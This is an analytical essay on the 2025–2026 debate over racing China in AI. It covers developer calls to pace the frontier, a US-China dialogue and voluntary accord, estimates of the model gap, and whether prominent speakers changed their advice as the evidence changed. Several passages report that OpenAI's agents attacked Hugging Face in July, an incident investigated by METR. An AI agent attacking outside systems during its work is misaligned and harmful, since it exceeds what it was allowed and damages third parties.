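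Trump's phrase "Whoever wins AI, wins" does not define winning, whereas in 2025 David Sacks had proposed a target of 80 percent of the market in five years. Taken literally, the phrase is closer to the older idea that the first country to build a superhuman AI would dominate the others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the United States might lose such a race, that the race could start a war, and that the AI itself might end up dominant. They also note that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint, like the program Aschenbrenner wanted in 2024, could provoke China into racing.

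Trump and Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, objected to the developers' proposal for opposite reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks saw the proposal as an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. The same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. If Trump was right that the rules could ruin these companies, their request for regulation is evidence that they were sincere.

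Sacks's stronger point was that if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei would reply that a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful one, which is the argument of the February policy. But he had committed Anthropic to take only one step alone, admitting evaluators, and it could have added at least a short delay. Sacks also pointed out that the companies faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the danger any less real.

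### A dialogue and a voluntary accord

While Trump was publicly refusing to slow down, his officials were preparing to talk to China. Reuters' sources expected the two governments to discuss frontier AI risks in mid-September, before Trump met Xi Jinping on the 24th. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

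A channel for reporting incidents is much less than an agreement on pace, but it could help build one. Rendall and his co-authors observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may overestimate its chances in a conflict. If two governments tell each other about accidents, each learns something about what the other's systems can do. The channel is also a small counterexample to Altman's 2024 claim that there was no third option. By 2 October, however, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

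On 29 September the heads of six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and no court can enforce the agreement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. A company could satisfy all of these measures while building AI as fast as before. They resemble Amodei's first step, although a visiting auditor may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Trump evidently did not think that audits would make America lose its lead, which weakens any objection he might make to compulsory audits on grounds of speed.

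In late November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for an AI law and reported what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A speed limit is a more definite request than "adequate time" for safety, provided that legislators can say how to measure speed. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei still asserted, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

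### Evidence, pressure or commercial position

The developers' new recommendations fit the new evidence they had. Neither of Amodei's two reasons concerns China. In the earlier formula pL − r, both raise r, the added harm from accidents, so someone could fear China as much as before and still change their advice. The Hugging Face attack is easier to check because METR investigated it from outside OpenAI, whereas the claim that AI was speeding up its own development rested largely on the companies' own accounts.

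Public pressure was growing too. By September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning, lawmakers were calling for new rules, and voters were becoming more negative about AI before the midterm elections. This pressure may have affected when Amodei published his essay and how well people received it. It explains less of what happened in July, when the employees signed their statement and Altman first spoke of pacing, within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

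The commercial explanation is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position gains if the race slows and everyone keeps their place. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, an objection that doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

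Commercial position only partly explains who supported the plan. It explains the opposition of Zuckerberg and Huang fairly well, since Zuckerberg's company trailed the leaders and Huang sells more chips when laboratories hurry. But Altman supported the plan even though Karpf thinks Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game", and so did Musk, who was further behind. Their support required little of them at the time, since nobody had yet limited anyone's speed. Admitting evaluators requires more, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do that.

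Anthropic's policy makes its motives especially hard to judge. In February it promised to delay dangerous models while it had a significant lead, and in September, when by Karpf's account it was ahead, it called for a slowdown. It would have acted in much the same way whether it was following that policy or protecting its profits. The two motives would conflict if Anthropic fell behind a careful competitor, because the policy would require it to match that competitor's safeguards before going further, while its investors would want it to catch up.

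## Did the arguments change when the evidence did?

Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast is the easiest to check because he gave dates. He was wrong to predict that China would catch up by 2020: the commission he chaired still put the United States ahead in 2021.

His next date, 2025, by which he expected China to be ahead, is harder to grade, because two good sources disagree about whether Chinese models were ever level or ahead that year. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports the index's findings that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, that the lead had changed hands several times since, and that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI, a research group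 that combines many tests into one score for each model, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Schmidt was closer to right about research. In 2024 China produced 17.8 percent of the world's AI papers and the United States 7.6 percent. Those figures measure quantity, but China was catching up in quality too. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers and China had 33. In 2024 the United States had 46 and China had 41. Schmidt's timing was too early for the best models, but he was right that China was gaining, and he was closer than anyone who told Washington in 2017 that China would not be a serious competitor.

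### What "eight months behind" means

NIST's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 shows where such a figure comes from. The testers treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

NIST estimated model ability and benchmark difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then drew trend lines through the best public American and Chinese models and found that the Chinese line was about eight months behind.

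The result averages five fields with equal weight, and V4 Pro did much better in some than in others. Both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but V4 Pro solved only 32 percent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro scored 74 to GPT-5.5's 81 on a well-known public programming test, and 44 to 78 on a private one. Somebody who looked only at the public tests could honestly report that China had almost caught up.

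In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models were four to seven months behind at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Both open models were Chinese, but AISI was not comparing countries. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between the US and China at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might be growing again.

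| Estimate (2026) | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, March | The best model from each country | 2.7 percent |
| NIST, April | V4 Pro and public American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January | The best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June | Chinese and American models | 6 percent |
| AISI, July | Open-weight and closed models, at hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
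| Tom's Hardware, November | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months |

We can convert a percentage lead into months only if we know how fast the score rises. If the top score on Stanford's measure rose by 4 percent a year, for example, a lead of 2.7 percent would equal eight months, and Stanford and NIST would agree.

A lag measured in months can also mislead, because it can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose the best American model gains one point a month and the best Chinese model is eight points behind, a lag of eight months. If both then improve twice as fast, the gap stays at eight points but the lag falls to four months. Epoch's four-month lag was a gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. So the shorter lag that AISI found does not necessarily mean that open models had narrowed the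 gap in hacking ability.

NIST also compared only publicly available models. OpenAI had a stronger, unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the American lead may be longer than the published figures.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It topped a popular coding leaderboard, but a joint British and American evaluation found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July, a technology executive told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all" (*Chinese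 AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind.

Four months after the executive's prediction, an article cited an estimate that the gap might be heading toward nine months, along with an Epoch figure of six to seven. The US government had tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rented computing to Chinese companies, and American laboratories had become better at blocking distillation. The best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, though the firm had recently changed its method in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. Since 2023, the measured gap has mostly been around half a year, and it has not shrunk steadily toward zero.

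### Is China racing?

China's companies can be close behind even if its government isn't racing to win. Transformer compares the AI+ Initiative, the national strategy that does not mention AGI, with the Internet+ plan of 2015, which aimed to spread an existing technology through the economy. The AI+ Initiative's most urgent purposes are growth and coping with demographic change. The government's main economic planning body has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which many countries used without any one of them winning. The phrase about AGI in the five-year plan of March 2026 may also mean less than it seems to in English, since the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

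Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, although this comparison probably misses a lot of Chinese state money, according to Stanford's index.

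There is also evidence that China is racing. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling a study session in October 2018 that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, which suggests that those companies badly want to stay near the frontier. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

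The shortage of chips makes Chinese laboratories' restraint hard to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for these laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money. If she is right, their restraint is partly a result of American export controls and could end if chips became plentiful.

Unlike most advocates of racing, the skeptics say what would change their minds. Transformer considers central control of computing a necessary condition for any serious state effort to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues look for secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. But the United States would fail these tests as well. Private companies own its computing, and it resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in the same summer that it published a plan with "Winning the Race"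 on the cover, as Phenomenal World points out. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the actual race to AGI is instead among mostly American companies. On that view, Altman described the race better in 2015, when he feared Google, than in 2024.

Beijing's intentions matter less than the skeptics suggest for how long an American lead would last. If American laboratories stopped tomorrow, Chinese companies working at their normal pace would catch up in about seven months, whether or not Beijing cared. Its intentions matter more for what would happen next and for the chance of an agreement. A government that wants AI mainly for factories and elder care gives up little by accepting limits on AGI.

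### What eight speakers did with new facts

The table covers eight people who argued about the speed of AI development at least three times, with a relevant new fact emerging in between. It includes only well-known people with a long public record. People who stop worrying about a rival tend to stop talking about it, so the table probably understates how often people change their minds.

| Speaker | Threat, evidence and advice | New fact, then next position | New fact, then next position | What changed |
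|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015: Google; AI looked unstoppable. Start a laboratory | China's 2017 plan. By 2024: democracies must build faster | 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. AI may need pacing | The reason, then the conclusion |
| Musk | 2016: DeepMind; Google's resources and Page's attitude. Compete | 2018: OpenAI looks too poor to catch up. Leaves its board | 2026: the attack. Supports pacing | The conclusion, twice |
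| Schmidt | 2017: China; Beijing's target dates. More research money and visas | 2021: America still ahead. $40 billion and chip controls | 2022: Congress funds chip factories. His new group says America is close to losing its position | The forecast softened and the requests grew |
| Zuckerberg | 2018: Chinese competitors; no evidence. Leave room to innovate | 2024: Meta has models that China could steal. Publish them | 2026: rivals' staff ask for brakes. Speed up at home, slow rivals abroad | The policy, but not the direction |
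| Andreessen | 2023: China; its networks, loans and apps. Maximum speed | 2025: R1. A "Sputnik moment" | 2025: federal testing rules are gone. His firm funds candidates who favor light regulation | Nothing |
| Amodei | 2024: autocracies; AI's use in propaganda and surveillance. Democracies should scale up fast | 2025: R1. Tighter chip controls | 2026: AI speeds up AI research, and the attack. Slow down, keep the controls | The conclusion on speed |
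| Sacks | January 2025: China; R1. Light rules | August 2025: GPT-5 disappoints, so AGI is not near. Light rules | July 2026: Kimi K3. Light rules | Only the reason |
| Trump | January 2025: China; R1. Compete harder | May 2026: America is clearly ahead. Avoid vetting that might cost the lead | Later in 2026: dangerous hacking abilities. A brief ban and voluntary audits, but no slowdown | The reason, and some actions |

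Sacks is the clearest case of a speaker who changed his reason but not his advice. He drew the same advice from a strong Chinese model, which is an argument for speed, and from distant AGI, which is an argument for caution. He may have had a third reason for light rules, independent of both, such as a general belief that regulation does more harm than good. If so, his advice did not depend on the news about China, and he could have given that reason instead.

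Schmidt's estimate changed with the evidence. He had given China three years to catch up, and his commission later gave it up to ten. Yet his requests grew. The commission could answer that the 2017 requests had been too small, and that Congress had asked it for a full program. But other things being equal, there is less need to hurry when a rival needs longer to catch up.

Musk came closest to keeping to a condition, since he left OpenAI once he thought it could not catch up with Google. But he made that judgment during a quarrel over control, and he later founded another AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote more formal conditions, but each dropped or weakened its own before having to act on it.

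News that a rival was strong sometimes made the people in the table hurry, as when Altman brought releases forward after R1. But none of the eight called for less haste on news that a rival was weak or further behind than expected, which breaks the rule about expected evidence. The three who came to favor a slower pace in 2026 were reacting to the dangers of American AI.

### Who gains from the argument

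*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes the most systematic case that self-interest shaped these arguments. It traces how technology companies and investors used the race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu retold much of this in Transformer, drawing mostly on advertisements, industry papers and testimony, and noting what each speaker stood to gain.

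One of her examples is Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, he took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Stanford's figures for 2025 show far more investment in the United States than in China, although he may have meant government or military spending. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The AI Now Institute calls the race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

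Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further in an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which compares the rhetoric of an AI race with the reality. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This claim is about who tells the story, so it can be true even if some of those actors believe it, and Rendall and colleagues think that some do.

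Anthropic is a partial exception. It wanted stricter chip controls, and Liu contrasts it with Nvidia and the trade group for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which opposed them. Amodei invoked China as often as anyone, but he did so to ask for a restriction on trade, while most companies did so to ask for freedom or money. Because the restriction hurts Anthropic's Chinese competitors, his request for it is weak evidence that he was disinterested.

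The main weakness of this kind of study is that it includes only people who both made the argument and gained from it. To learn how much self-interest matters, we would also need people who stood to gain but kept quiet, and people who made the argument with nothing to gain. A better test is to compare how different businesses responded to the same facts about China. Altman and Zuckerberg disagreed about publishing models in the same week of 2024, and Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed about chip sales in 2025. All four named the same rival, and each favored the policy that suited their own business. Self-interest explains their different requests much better than anything they could have learned about China.

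Liu discloses an interest too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the center where she is a resident journalist. She says the foundation also helped shape Biden's chip policy through grants to CSET and RAND, and that it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Because it works on catastrophic risks, it would presumably prefer less talk of racing. This interest is a reason to check her claims rather than reject them.

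The companies deserve the same treatment. Suppose a listener gives the claim that China is close a probability of 0.5, and a chip company would make the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. After hearing it, the listener should believe it with probability

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) ≈ 0.51.

A warning from an interested party is almost no evidence for or against the claim. Listeners have to judge the claim by the measurements, which do put China fairly close.

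People who explain every position by self-interest can also end up like the accusers Friedrich Spee described in witch trials, who took both good and bad conduct as proof of guilt. Critics say laboratories want profits when they ask for speed, and want to entrench themselves when they ask for a slower pace. Both charges may be true, but if self-interest could explain either request, then the one a laboratory actually makes is not evidence of self-interest.

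The second objection to calling the race a fiction is that it may become real. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, and Liu calls that story a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. There were signs of this in Washington in 2026. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting any other nation set the global standard. Each such exchange gives Beijing a little more reason to doubt that America would keep to an agreement. A critic who was right in 2018 that China was not racing would have to check the evidence again each year, as advocates of speed should.

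### Could the same advice have been right all along?

The most charitable explanation for a conclusion that never changed is that it was correct all along. If the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed near seven months since 2023, the chance that slowing down would forfeit the lead may not have changed much either, and an honest person could have given the same advice every year. Whether this defense works depends on what the advice opposed. The table shows how many months of lead would remain after a single delay to American models, using Epoch's range of gaps and assuming that Chinese developers keep their pace.

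| Delay | Smallest gap (4 months) | Average gap (7 months) | Largest gap (14 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, such as a safety test | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 months, as in the 2023 pause letter | −2 | 1 | 8 |
| 12 months | −8 | −5 | 2 |

At nearly every point since 2023, anyone who thought America's lead over China worth keeping could reasonably have opposed a year-long pause by America alone. Senator Rounds's worry about the six-month pause also looks more reasonable now that there are figures for the gap. At the average gap, China would have almost caught up in those six months, but it would not have overtaken America.

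The same reasoning doesn't work against a month of testing, because a month's delay would have left America ahead even when its lead was smallest. A defender of speed would have to show that every model would need another month of testing and that this would delay the next model. Yet many of these speakers used the same warning about China to oppose measures whether they would delay AI by weeks or by years. Sacks used it against Biden's reporting rules, for example, and Trump used it against government vetting.

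The explanation that speakers learned from the evidence fits 2026 best. Amodei and Altman changed their advice soon after new, checkable events, and in the direction those events supported. The explanation fits earlier years poorly, because the advice to hurry persisted through both good and bad news about China. In those years, it is easier to find speakers who recommended a policy that suited their business, or who would have opposed regulation anyway, than speakers who had worked out how much delay a given lead would allow.

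If the gap is widening to nine months, as reports from November suggest, the argument against delay should change slightly. In July, Kimi K3 was a reason to fear delay. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is now 18 points behind on the index where K3 once ranked third, and a safety test lasting a month or two would put less of the lead at risk than it would have in the summer.
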